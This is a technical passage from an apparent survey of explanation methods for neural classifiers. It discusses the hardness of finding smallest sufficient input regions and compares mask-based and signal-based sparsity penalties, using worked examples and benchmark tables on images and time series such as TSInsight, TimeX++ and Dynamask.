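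The gap may be wider for images, but these experiments couldn't measure it because no search for a smallest region finished within an hour for networks that distinguished two handwritten digits. The subset-minimal regions averaged about 500 of the 784 pixels (64%), even though the networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons.

The order of removal also changed which pixels remained. When the search removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it kept the bottom part of the digit. Ignatiev and colleagues call this result logically correct but say it gives no reasonable hint of why the image got its label. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave a different region, and starting with the dark pixels gave another. All of these regions have the same guarantee, so it doesn't help a reader choose among them.

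### Why no quick method can guarantee the smallest region

A recording with 150 entries has 2¹⁵⁰ possible regions, about 10⁴⁵. A clever method might avoid checking them all, but several proofs show limits on what such methods can achieve. In these proofs, a method counts as quick if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study inputs made of zeros and ones. They call a region δ-relevant if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when the region's entries are fixed and all others are random. Deciding whether a δ-relevant region of a given size exists is hard because there are many regions to choose from, and checking even one exactly means counting how many ways of filling in the other entries leave the prediction unchanged.

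Random sampling makes the check much easier in practice, if borderline cases don't matter. But Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the search remains hard even when borderline cases are ignored. Unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, no quick method can guarantee a region within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of entries and α is any fixed number above zero. Returning the whole input is always within a factor of d, so in the worst case a quick method can guarantee hardly anything better than that.

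TSInsight fills everything outside the region with zeros, so one run of the classifier shows whether the region is sufficient. Finding a smallest region is still hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that with a fixed fill, this search is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. They also prove that approximating the smallest region is about as intractable as in Wäldchen and colleagues' setting. The search is harder still if the region must remain sufficient under every fill within a stated distance, because checking even one region is then difficult.

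Finding the smallest sufficient region is also NP-hard for decision trees, as *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) recounts, even though people often regard trees as directly readable.

These results concern the worst case. The smallest region may be much easier to find for a particular classifier, and Bassan and colleagues note that the theorems don't directly determine how long approximate methods take in practice. But the theorems rule out a general guarantee that training will find the smallest region. TSInsight's training isn't guaranteed to minimize its own loss either, and Siddiqui and colleagues report that it often failed to converge.

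### What makes a classifier easier to explain

The difficulty comes largely from interactions between entries. In an *additive* network, the score is the sum of separate contributions from each entry, so we can calculate how much each entry could lower the score if it were free to change. A region is sufficient as long as the possible losses from the free entries don't add up to more than the predicted class's winning margin.

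Suppose the margin is 5 and freeing each of four entries could lower the score by 1, 1, 2 and 4. If we free the entries with the smallest losses first, the total loss is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and only the entry with a loss of 4 must stay in the region. If we free that entry first, we can free only one more, with a loss of 1, for a total of 5. The remaining two entries form a region that is subset-minimal but twice as large as necessary. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates the same contrast between subset-minimal and smallest regions.

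For additive networks, the number of checks needed to find a smallest region grows only in proportion to the number of entries. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that this advantage disappears when entries interact, even if each interaction involves at most a small, fixed number of entries. In the worst case, finding a smallest region is then as hard as for an unrestricted network.

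They offer two ways around the problem. One is to use networks whose interactions overlap very little. The other is to require a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which a free entry can take a different value in each interaction that includes it. This separates the interactions, which makes them easy to analyse, but it can reject regions that are actually sufficient. In their example, two interactions share a free entry and contribute −2 and 3, or 3 and −2, depending on its value. The total is always 1, so the prediction is safe. If the entry could take a different value in each interaction, both could contribute −2, for a total of −4.

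On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues' methods found much smaller regions than standard removal did. Their networks were also much more accurate than purely additive ones. But these methods need the classifier to have a particular structure, while TSInsight is meant to explain any existing classifier.

Zero fill also makes it harder to test whether a region is minimal. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a region as minimal if removing any single entry makes it insufficient. This works when a sufficient region must preserve the prediction under every possible fill, because adding entries to such a region can never make it insufficient, but with zero fill it can. Suppose a classifier returns "odd" when an odd number of entries are non-zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Removing one entry leaves two, which changes the prediction, so a search that removes one entry at a time stops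 immediately and returns all three, even though a single entry is sufficient. The same kind of search on TSInsight's output could therefore find nothing to remove even when most of the region is superfluous.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers regions that preserve a prediction with a stated probability when the fill varies across a collection of examples. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a subset-minimal region of this kind for every neural network.

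### How small the regions are in practice

Recent methods can handle larger networks, but they don't agree on the size of a minimal region. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use approximate bounds on a network's output to discard many pixels at once, and can then pass the remainder to VERIX+, an existing method that produces subset-minimal regions. They compared this combination with VERIX+ alone:

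| Dataset and network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 | 224 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 | 114 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 |

The numbers are average region sizes, and every region is subset-minimal, meaning that nothing can be dropped from it. Proving this is weak evidence that a region is small. On the convolutional digit network, the two methods' averages differ by 46 pixels. Neither method always finds the smaller region. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME alone reached an average of 322 pixels in about 7 seconds, without proving that its regions were minimal. VERIX+ took 185 seconds to find larger regions that it could prove were minimal.

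Boumazouza and colleagues also point out a circularity. The size of the result depends heavily on the order in which a method tries to remove entries, but choosing a good order requires knowing which entries matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

Bassan and colleagues avoid searching altogether by training a network to return a sufficient region along with its prediction, with an L1 penalty on the selection. For handwritten digits, they trained separate versions with different fills:

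| Fill during training | Average region, share of pixels | Share of regions that were sufficient with that fill |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.65% | 99.1% |
| The most harmful values within a set distance | 1.42% | 99.3% |
| Zero | 23.69% | 96.5% |

The zero-fill regions are about 36 times as large as the random-fill regions, at roughly 186 pixels compared with 5. The fill may not account for the whole difference, because the networks also differ, since each learned to classify and explain together. Bassan and colleagues suggest that a fixed fill pushes the network towards inputs unlike its normal data. TSInsight also uses a zero fill, which may be a poor choice for someone who wants the smallest region.

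The size of the region also depends on the weight of the L1 penalty. When the weight was reduced almost to zero, the average region settled at 50% of the pixels. This is because the network starts with random selection values, and a threshold of 0.5 turns these into a region containing about half the pixels. That is enough to keep the prediction, so there is little pressure during training to change the values. The size of a learned region can therefore depend more on the starting values than on how many pixels the classifier needs.

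On ImageNet photographs, smaller regions were less reliable, so comparing explanations by size alone would favour the least reliable method. One existing search method kept 0.15% of the image on average, but only 77% of its regions were sufficient when the other pixels could change within a set distance. Another kept 79% of the image, and 91% of its regions were sufficient. Bassan and colleagues' network kept 0.46%, and 81% of its regions were sufficient, but its classification accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

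### Putting a price on changes to the prediction

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat this exchange between size and reliability as the definition of the problem. They borrow the idea from data compression, where a shorter description of a signal usually means a larger error. Let S be a region, and let y be an input that agrees with x on S and is random elsewhere. The *distortion* is the average of half the squared change in the classifier's score:

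D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ]

The rate-distortion function R(ε) is then the size of the smallest region with a distortion of at most ε. The smallest region therefore depends on how much change in the score the reader will accept.

Finding R(ε) exactly is as hard as the problems above, so Macdonald and colleagues replace the region with a mask s and minimise D(s) + λ‖s‖₁. They describe the L1 norm as the natural relaxation of region size. When every mask value is 0 or 1, the norm equals the number of entries selected, whatever their amplitudes. They claim only that gradient descent will find a stationary point, where the slope is zero, which may not be the lowest point.

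To compare methods, they started with a random input, restored the original pixels in each method's order of importance, and measured how quickly the score returned to its original value, averaged over 50 images per dataset. On handwritten digits, the score recovered fastest with their method. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, their method did best when only a few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better after that. We would expect this from a method that looks for a small region, since it ranks the most important pixels well but its ranking of the rest is less informative.

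### Small regions that are hard to read

The remaining premise equates the complexity of an explanation with the size of its region. But an output can look simple by one measure and complex by another. *Entropy* measures how evenly the total amplitude is spread. If p_i is the share of the total that entry i holds, the entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one entry holds everything. The *Gini index*, better known as a measure of income inequality, is zero when all entries are equal and approaches one when a single entry out of many holds everything. Compare two outputs:

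| Measure | (9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (5, 5, 0, 0) | Simpler output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zero entries | 4 | 2 | the second |
| L1 norm | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.69 | the first |
| Gini index | 0.72 | 0.50 | the first |

Entropy and the Gini index match what a reader would see on a heat map, where the first output would look like a single bright point. They also suit TSInsight's output because, unlike a count of nonzero values, they don't need a cutoff for values that are almost zero.

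None of these four measures takes account of position, so a region of six torque readings would get the same values wherever the readings fell, as long as their amplitudes were the same. If the readings are steps 20 to 25, an engineer can describe the region in a few words and look for an event at that time, but if they are steps 3, 11, 19, 28, 36 and 47, the engineer has six separate moments to explain.

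This happens with real images too. Suhail and colleagues found that penalising only the number of selected pixels often produced scattered speckles, which are harder to interpret than a connected patch. They added a total variation term, which penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, and noted that minimality doesn't strictly require it. They stopped optimising for size alone so that people could read the result. LIME avoids most of the problem by treating a patch of similar neighbouring pixels as one unit, so an explanation with ten units can cover thousands of pixels and still be easy to read.

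Kolek and colleagues' method, CartoonX, changes the units in another way, by applying the rate-distortion approach to *wavelet coefficients* instead of pixels. A wavelet transform describes a signal as a sum of patterns with different positions and widths, and each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern. Kolek and colleagues argue that pixel-sparse explanations look rough and jittery, whereas a few wavelet coefficients can describe smooth areas separated by sharp edges, which is roughly what photographs consist of.

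How simple a signal seems depends on the units used to describe it, as the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, shows. The step signal (5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9) has eight non-zero entries but only two non-zero Haar coefficients, one for the average and one for the step in the middle. The spike signal (0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0) has one non-zero entry but four non-zero coefficients. A penalty on the number of non-zero entries therefore favors the spike, while the same penalty on Haar coefficients favors the step.

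Kolek and colleagues report that CartoonX achieves lower distortion with fewer coefficients than competing methods. Those coefficients may still cover a large region, because one coefficient for a wide pattern can affect much of the image. Kolek and colleagues argue that the choice of units should depend on what a person wants to ask about the signal. Single readings suit the isolated spikes in TSInsight's synthetic machine data. If a fault instead raised the temperature to a new level and kept it there, two wavelet coefficients could describe the change, while a sparse set of readings would show only scattered points along it.

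## Is it better to penalise a mask than the reconstructed signal?

TSInsight's penalty charges each entry according to its amplitude, and a separate reconstruction term has to keep the output in line with the input. Recent image methods avoid both by having the network output a mask. For an input x, the network returns a mask m, and the frozen classifier receives m · x. Training then lowers

L(Φ(m · x), y) + β ‖m‖₁

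Some papers still call this network an autoencoder because it has an encoder and a decoder, although it is no longer trained to reproduce its input.

With a mask, keeping an entry at its full value adds β to the loss, whether the value is 0.1 or 3. The network can't move or create a spike, because any mask value multiplied by zero is still zero. The loss therefore doesn't need the reconstruction term that kept large irrelevant entries in the output.

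### The four-entry example with a mask

Take the input (3, 2, 1, 0.1) again, with a classifier that turns the score 2x₂ + x₃ into a probability. With a mask, the score becomes 4m₂ + m₃. Let β be 0.2.

Raising m₂ lowers the classification loss at a rate of 4(1 − p) and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.2. These rates are equal when p = 0.95, which requires a score of 2.94 and so an m₂ of 0.74. At that point, raising m₃ would lower the classification loss at a rate of only 0.05, so m₃ stays at zero. The best mask is therefore (0, 0.74, 0, 0). It removes the large irrelevant entry, which remained, with a value of 1.00, when the penalty was on the signal and the loss included a weak reconstruction term.

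For the input (3, 0, 1, 0.1), the mask also avoids adding evidence that isn't in the recording. The signal version put a nonzero value in the second entry, while the best mask, (0, 0, 1, 0), keeps the recorded value in the third.

The classification term pulls m_i upwards with a strength of −g_i(x_i − b_i), where g_i is the slope of the classification term at that entry and b_i is the baseline value, here zero. If the classifier ignores an entry, there is no pull, so the penalty removes the entry however large it is. Amplitude still matters for the entries the classifier uses, because a small value gives a weak pull and a value equal to the baseline gives none. A mask with a zero fill and TSInsight therefore both miss a meaningful flat stretch in a heart trace. A mask can mark the stretch if the fill is a normal heartbeat, but TSInsight has no such choice of fill.

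Penalising a mask can still dim entries, as penalising the reconstructed signal does, because the L1 norm measures total brightness. Here the mask keeps the second entry at 74% of its value, which gives a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.22 at full strength.

### A mask trained for a single image

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, add several terms to this basic loss. They train a small U-Net, an encoder-decoder network with direct links that carry fine detail across, from scratch for every image. Its loss has seven parts:

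- Activation matching penalises differences between the classifier's internal responses to the original image and to the masked one, at several layers.
- A KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, compares the class probabilities for the two images.
- Cross-entropy rewards the class that the classifier predicted for the original.
- The area term is the L1 norm of the mask.
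- The binarisation term adds up m − m² over all pixels. This is zero when m is 0 or 1 and largest when m is 0.5.
- Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values.
- A robustness term fills the removed pixels with random noise and again rewards the predicted class.

Using the predicted class avoids TSInsight's problem with wrongly classified inputs. Matching activations is also stricter than matching the label, since two images can get the same label for different reasons. Because most terms use a zero fill and the last uses noise, the region has to work with both.

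A threshold turns the mask into zeros and ones. Because the threshold has no useful gradient, training uses a *straight-through estimator*, which computes gradients as if the threshold had left the values unchanged.

The binarisation term needs careful weighting. In the four-entry example, a weight of 0.15 makes (0, 1, 0, 0) the best mask, which removes the dimming. A weight of 0.3 has the same best mask, but training may not find it. If an ignored entry's mask value starts above 0.83, raising it to 1 lowers the loss, because the binarisation penalty falls by more than the area penalty rises. Suhail and colleagues' published area weights are always several times their binarisation weights, which avoids this problem.

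Total variation can also make the mask keep irrelevant pixels. A one-pixel hole in a kept region creates four differences with its neighbours, whereas filling it adds one pixel to the area. For one photograph of a house finch, Suhail and colleagues gave the total variation and area terms a weight of 15 each. If both terms are plain sums, as in the published formulas, the hole adds 60 to the penalty and filling it adds 15, so the mask will include the pixel even if the classifier ignores it. An isolated pixel that the classifier uses adds 75, compared with 15 from the area term alone. Total variation suits photographs of solid objects, but it would be a poor choice for TSInsight's synthetic recordings, where the evidence is an isolated spike.

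### What the masks showed

Suhail and colleagues first applied the method to ResNet-18, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The mask kept about 5% of the pixels in a picture of an Entlebucher mountain dog. In a picture of an otter, it kept about 2%, mostly on the face and fur.

Some of the most useful examples are images the classifier got wrong. It labelled a wooden toilet seat as a paintbrush, and the mask kept almost only the decorative print on the seat. The classifier also labelled a stinkhorn mushroom as a goldfish, and the mask included much of the background.

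EXP-CAM, the extended version, covers five ImageNet classifiers and a small network for handwritten digits. On digits, the masks kept 1–2% of the pixels, or roughly 8 to 16 out of 784. Suhail and colleagues call these masks more faithful than the much larger regions that solver-based methods find. But EXP-CAM's masks can be smaller because they meet a weaker requirement. EXP-CAM trains only against samples of random noise, while a solver's guarantee covers every permitted change to the other pixels.

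EXP-CAM also traces the masked image through the classifier. It keeps the internal channels that respond most strongly and scores the links between them by weight size and response strength. The resulting diagram is much simpler than the one for the full image. It shows where activity is strong, but Suhail and colleagues don't report switching those channels off to test whether the prediction depends on them.

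In the Entlebucher example, the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 on the original image to 0.53 on the masked one. Suhail and colleagues attribute this to the removal of irrelevant background. Confidence rose in all eight examples for which they give both figures. For a picture of Granny Smith apples, it rose from 0.10 to 0.62.

The loss also contributes to such jumps in confidence. Its KL term should discourage them, but its cross-entropy term rewards a higher probability, and the published weights on cross-entropy are 3 to 16 times as large as those on KL. Training therefore favours masks that make the image more convincing to the classifier than the original, and the mask's outline may itself supply some of the evidence. A region that raises the confidence from 0.10 to 0.62 preserves the label but not the classifier's uncertainty, which an explanation should also account for.

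### How much the size depends on the weights

When Suhail and colleagues used only the activation-matching losses, the mask covered nearly the whole image, which confirms that preserving the classifier's behaviour doesn't by itself produce sparsity. With heavy area and total variation weights, the mask shrank to a small patch. With lighter weights it covered more of the dog, and without the area term it covered the whole animal, much like an image-segmentation mask. At one setting it included the dog's leash, which they interpret as a sign that the classifier associates leashes with dogs. This is the most interesting finding, and a heavier penalty might have hidden it by removing the leash from the mask.

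They also chose the weights separately for different images. For the same type of classifier, EfficientNet, the area weight was 15 for the house finch, 45 for zucchini and 80 for a window shade. A figure such as 2% or 5% therefore depends on the researchers' settings as well as the classifier, and isn't comparable between images.

The evidence on photographs consists of selected examples. Neither paper reports the average region size over a set of photographs, the share of masks that keep the prediction, or a comparison of the masks with other methods on a common test. The method can produce small regions that keep a label, but how often it does so, and with how much tuning, is unknown.

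### When the penalty only dims the image

A mask of 0.3 everywhere has the same L1 norm as a mask that keeps 30% of the pixels at full strength and removes the rest. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) object to the L1 penalty for this reason in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. A network can often satisfy the penalty by dimming the whole image without selecting any part of it.

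Uniform dimming doesn't happen in the four-entry example, because the penalty removes the ignored entries completely and dims only the one that matters. It can happen when the classifier's output barely depends on overall brightness. Many networks rescale their internal signals, so a darker copy of an image may get the same prediction. Halving every mask value then halves the penalty while barely changing the classifier's output. As the mask gets fainter, removing an irrelevant pixel also reduces the penalty by less. In the example, an ignored entry adds 0.2 to the penalty at full strength but only 0.002 at 1% strength, so there is hardly any pressure to remove it.

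Filling the masked-out part of the image with noise gives some protection against uniformly faint masks. Lowering a mask value then mixes noise into the pixel instead of just darkening it, so a uniformly faint mask makes the whole image noisy and harder to classify.

Formby and colleagues use a noise fill and replace the L1 penalty. They fit a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve for numbers between 0 and 1, to the values in each mask. The loss penalises the KL divergence between this curve and a target beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5. The target has peaks near 0 and 1 and an average of 0.29. A mask of 0.29 everywhere has the right average but no spread, so it gets a large penalty. A total variation penalty keeps the mask smooth.

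They train their mask network and classifier together, using both masked and complete images for the classifier. On ImageNet, their classifier reached 68.02% accuracy on masked images, compared with 70.22% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, the drop was larger, from 75.47% to 67.04%.

The masks' ranking of pixels was tested on 500 ImageNet images by restoring pixels to a noise image in order of mask value and measuring the average probability of the predicted class along the way. The average was 57.46%, compared with 57.20% for a ranking by occlusion. When pixels were removed in the same order, where a lower score is better, the masks averaged 16.01% and occlusion 18.66%. The masks therefore ranked pixels about as well as occlusion in the first test and somewhat better in the second.

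The results support the claim that some sparsity term is necessary. Without one, the CIFAR-100 masks were almost uniformly white, and the restoration score fell from 61.06% to 27.35%. But Formby and colleagues don't include an L1 penalty in this comparison, so they haven't shown that their replacement works better or that L1 would have caused dimming.

The target distribution also requires about the same amount of masking in every image, whatever the image contains. In abdominal ultrasound scans, masking the black background met much of this requirement, and the masks often kept the whole central area of the scan. A fixed penalty per pixel adapts better to such cases. Because the classifier learns alongside the mask network, the method can't explain a classifier that is already trained and must stay unchanged.

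### Paying for entries instead of brightness

Dimming an entry to half strength halves its penalty. Li and Ji (2019), in *Neural Image Compression and Explanation*, remove most of this advantage with an L0 penalty. They give each pixel a random binary gate that is open with probability π. The average number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly, so training can lower it directly.

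In the four-entry example, if the gates are independent and each open gate adds 0.2 to the loss, the average loss is linear in each gate's probability of being open. It therefore reaches its minimum with every probability at 0 or 1. At that minimum only the second gate is open, so the second entry keeps its full value of 2 and the classifier's probability is 0.98.

With thousands of pixels, there are too many combinations of gates to average over, so Li and Ji approximate the gates with the *hard concrete* distribution. They draw a continuous random number, stretch its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. This produces exact zeros and ones quite often while still giving a gradient. The penalty depends on the probability that the gate isn't zero. With their settings, a gate whose typical value is 0.5 has an 83% chance of being above zero,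 so dimming an entry by half reduces its penalty by only about a sixth.

Li and Ji tested the method on frozen classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs and Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. On Caltech256, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with random values reduced accuracy far more than replacing randomly chosen ones. Their generator took 0.59 seconds for 1,000 images because, like TSInsight, it learns from a whole dataset and then needs only one pass per image. In one example, the classifier mislabelled a hummingbird as a bread maker, and the mask covered both the bird and its feeder.

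The masks usually covered whole objects, so they were not close to the smallest sufficient region. For the digits, the generator was a single convolutional layer, so each mask value could depend only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Such a network can learn to detect pen strokes but not to pick out the stroke that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. When Li and Ji applied the Caltech256 generator to ImageNet, it worked well on classes it had been trained on and poorly on others, which suggests that it had learned to recognise particular objects.

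Another remedy is to fix the mask's size in advance. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for the mask of a given area that gives the highest class score. They sort the mask values and penalise their distance from a list of zeros followed by the required number of ones. If one entry in four should be kept, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). A mask of 0.25 everywhere has the right total but is far from this target. Choosing the area is difficult. In the four-entry example, an area of one gives the second entry and an area of two adds the third, but an area of three forces the mask to include an entry that the classifier does not use. They therefore try several areas and look for the smallest one that produces a high enough score.

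Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, relax this requirement. They train one network to produce masks for a frozen image classifier, with a loss that penalises the average mask value and mask areas outside a permitted range. The settings therefore don't need to change with the size of the object in each image. *SSplain* (2026), developed for diagnosing an eye disease in premature babies from retinal images, returns to hard limits, this time on both sparsity and smoothness. Its optimisation method alternates between improving the explanation and enforcing these constraints.

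The four-entry example shows what each approach asks the user to choose:

| Control on the mask | Best mask | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | (0, 0.74, 0, 0) | a price for brightness |
| L1 penalty and binarisation | (0, 1, 0, 0) | two weights that have to suit each other |
| Random gates | (0, 1, 0, 0) | a price for each open gate |
| Fixed area of one entry | (0, 1, 0, 0) | the size of the region |

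When two identical entries were each enough for the prediction, TSInsight's penalty on the reconstructed signal kept both or neither, whatever its setting. A plain L1 mask can't reliably isolate one of them either. Gates and binarisation also solve this problem, because the penalty on a binary mask counts each kept entry separately, so the best solution keeps only one. Training can still stop at a larger region.

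### Penalising a signal that can't invent evidence

It is also possible to keep the penalty on the signal and prevent it from inventing anything. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations Based on the Missing*, search for a *pertinent positive*, a small part of the input that is enough for the predicted class. They search directly for a signal δ that contains only what is already in the input, and minimise

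c · f(δ) + β ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

Here f(δ) is low when the classifier gives δ the original class by a clear margin, and c is the weight on this term. The L1 norm and the squared L2 norm keep δ small. AE is an autoencoder pretrained to copy examples from the data. It copies unfamiliar signals badly, so the last term penalises a δ that doesn't look like real data. This method uses the autoencoder to check whether the explanation is realistic, whereas TSInsight uses one to produce the explanation.

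If each δ_i lies between zero and x_i, we can write it as m_i x_i, with m_i between 0 and 1, and the L1 norm of δ becomes the sum of m_i|x_i|. Penalising the signal is then the same as penalising a mask whose entries are weighted by |x_i|. In the four-entry example, keeping the 3 would add thirty times as much to the penalty as keeping the 0.1. This may be reasonable for a handwritten digit, where an explanation should use as little ink as possible. It makes less sense for a sensor recording, where a large reading is no harder to understand than a small one.

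The squared L2 norm works against a small region because it penalises one large value more than two moderate values with the same sum. The realism term can too, since few real examples are almost empty.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also look for *pertinent negatives*, small additions that would change the prediction. For example, an open-topped 4 stays a 4 partly because there is no stroke across the top to make it a 9. A mask that can only keep or remove ink cannot represent such additions.

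### Learned masks for time series

Masks have also become common for time series. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) describes the objective these methods share, which is to keep the prediction on the altered recording close to the prediction on the original while penalising the size of the mask, for instance by its L1 norm. The methods differ mainly in how they replace the masked-out values and in what they add to the penalty.

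*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) introduces Dynamask, which fills masked entries using nearby readings and can also penalise jumps in the mask from one time step to the next. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) argues that there is little reason to use a fixed fill for data that change over time, and learns the replacement values together with the mask. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) calls this method ExtremalMask and credits it with preserving patterns across the whole recording. However, a fill based on the whole recording may itself contain evidence the classifier can use, so masking an entry may not fully remove it.

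TimeX trains a surrogate, a simpler model that has to behave consistently with the original, and uses a mask to explain it. Its successor, TimeX++, is designed to avoid giving the classifier unnatural inputs. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one network gives each entry a probability π of being in the mask. A second network uses the recording and the mask to generate a complete, realistic recording for the classifier.

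The sparsity term in TimeX++ is weaker than it sounds. It penalises the KL divergence between each entry's probability π and a chosen value r:

π log(π / r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π) / (1 − r))

For attributions, Zheng and colleagues set r to 0.5 by default. The penalty is then 0.69 at both π = 0 and π = 1, and zero at π = 0.5, so an entry that has no effect on the prediction drifts towards a probability of one half rather than zero. This can still produce a good ranking, because useful entries get higher probabilities than the rest, but it doesn't favour a small region. With r = 0.1, which they use to generate altered recordings, the penalty is 2.30 at π = 1 and 0.11 at π = 0, so leaving an entry out is penalised much less than keeping it.

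They also penalise differences between neighbouring probabilities, on the grounds that meaningful features usually occupy continuous stretches instead of isolated spikes.

The most recent comparison found is in *CoLaX*. It scores how well each method ranks the entries in a reference region, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. These are the results for heart recordings and for a synthetic dataset in which the same short pattern appears in different contexts:

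| Method | Heart recordings | Synthetic patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.418 | 0.363 |
| Dynamask | 0.328 | 0.325 |
| TimeX | 0.472 | 0.369 |
| TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.368 |
| ShapeX | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| CoLaX | 0.741 | 0.933 |

ShapeX and CoLaX first find short stretches that resemble learned patterns, then remove and restore whole stretches in different combinations to measure their effect on the prediction, rather than learning a sparse mask for single entries. CoLaX also takes account of the rest of the recording, which is what the synthetic data test. ShapeX beats CoLaX on two other measures for the heart recordings.

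The table's heart figures for the older methods match those of Zheng and colleagues to three decimal places, so they may come from earlier runs. Fresh runs don't always agree with earlier ones. On one synthetic dataset with four channels, Zheng and colleagues report 0.759 for TimeX++ and 0.688 for TimeX. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 0.688 for TimeX but only 0.666 for TimeX++, which puts TimeX++ below TimeX.

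Learned masks can also perform worse than integrated gradients. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) compared the methods on predictions of death in hospital. They removed the 50 highest-ranked entries one at a time and added up the change in the prediction at each step. They also removed the top 20% all at once and counted how many predictions stayed the same.

| Method | Total change, one at a time (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged, all together (lower is better) |
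|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% |
| ExtremalMask | 0.204 | 93.2% |
| TimeX | 0.064 | 97.4% |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 98.7% |

ExtremalMask does best when the entries are removed all at once, and integrated gradients does best when they are removed one at a time. Jang and colleagues explain that removing entries together makes evidence for and against a class cancel out. If removing one entry lowers a probability by 0.3 and removing another raises it by 0.3, the joint change is zero, but the sizes of the separate changes add up to 0.6. They also found that mask methods tend to give no importance to evidence against the prediction. This is a fault if the aim is to list everything that influenced the classifier, but a mask trained to keep a prediction is supposed to leave such evidence out.

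Yeo and colleagues found a similar weakness in Dynamask. It scored below integrated gradients for all five models on their removal test for hospital predictions (0.019 against 0.060 for one model). They didn't test ExtremalMask or TimeX.

A mask can also keep a prediction without containing anything the prediction needs. In one epilepsy recording, Ma and colleagues found that the half of the entries ranked highest by TimeX, TimeX++ or their own method was enough to keep the prediction. But removing TimeX's half lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for their method. The entries TimeX ranked lower must therefore have contained enough evidence too. An L1 penalty doesn't favour a half the prediction needs over one it doesn't need if both keep the prediction equally well.

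None of these comparisons includes TSInsight, so there is no direct test of a penalised mask against a penalised signal on time series. The case for the mask therefore rests on how the penalties work. A penalised mask removes entries the classifier ignores, whatever their size, can't add evidence that wasn't in the input, and requires an explicit choice of what replaces the removed entries. These are good reasons to prefer a mask for finding a region, provided that something other than a plain L1 norm stops it from dimming the entries it keeps.

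### What only a reconstructed signal can show

A reconstructed signal can take values that a mask can't produce, because a mask can only move an entry between its recorded value and the fill. For example, suppose the toy classifier, which looks for jumps of more than 2 between neighbouring readings, receives the flat recording (5, 5, 5, 5, 5). If the fill is 5, every mask returns the same recording. A network free to change the values could return (5, 5, 7.1, 5, 5), showing how large a spike would have to be to change the prediction.

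TimeX++, by Zheng and colleagues, has a separate mode in which the mask sets where the recording may change and a generator produces new values there so that the classifier predicts a different class. On heart recordings, this mode changed 8.4% of the entries on average and produced the desired class 84.8% of the time. An older method, CoMTE, succeeded every time but changed every entry. TimeX++ made larger changes to the entries it altered, and on the distance measure that gives large changes more weight, its results were about twice as far from the originals as CoMTE's.

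TSInsight's decoder has the same freedom, but it is trained to keep the classifier's prediction correct rather than to change it. When it makes an entry larger than in the recording, this can show that a higher value would have given the classifier stronger evidence for the correct class. A mask with a zero fill can't show this because it can never raise an entry above its recorded value. But TSInsight's output doesn't mark which values the autoencoder kept and which it changed, so a reader has to compare it with the original recording.

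## Does the surviving region show what the classifier actually used?

A region can be enough for a prediction even if the classifier made no use of it when it received the whole input. Suppose a recording has one spike in torque and another in temperature. Let a be 1 if the torque spike is present and 0 if it isn't, and let b do the same for the temperature spike. The classifier computes the score

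6a + 3b(1 − a) − 2

and turns it into a probability of "anomalous" with the logistic function.

| Torque spike | Temperature spike | Score | Probability of "anomalous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 4 | 0.98 |
| present | removed | 4 | 0.98 |
| removed | present | 1 | 0.73 |
| removed | removed | −2 | 0.12 |

The temperature spike alone is enough for the classifier to label the recording anomalous. But on the complete recording, the factor 1 − a is zero, so the spike adds nothing and removing it leaves the score at 4. The classifier relied on torque, so an engineer given the spike as the explanation would attribute the prediction to the wrong sensor.

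### Testing reliance on the whole input

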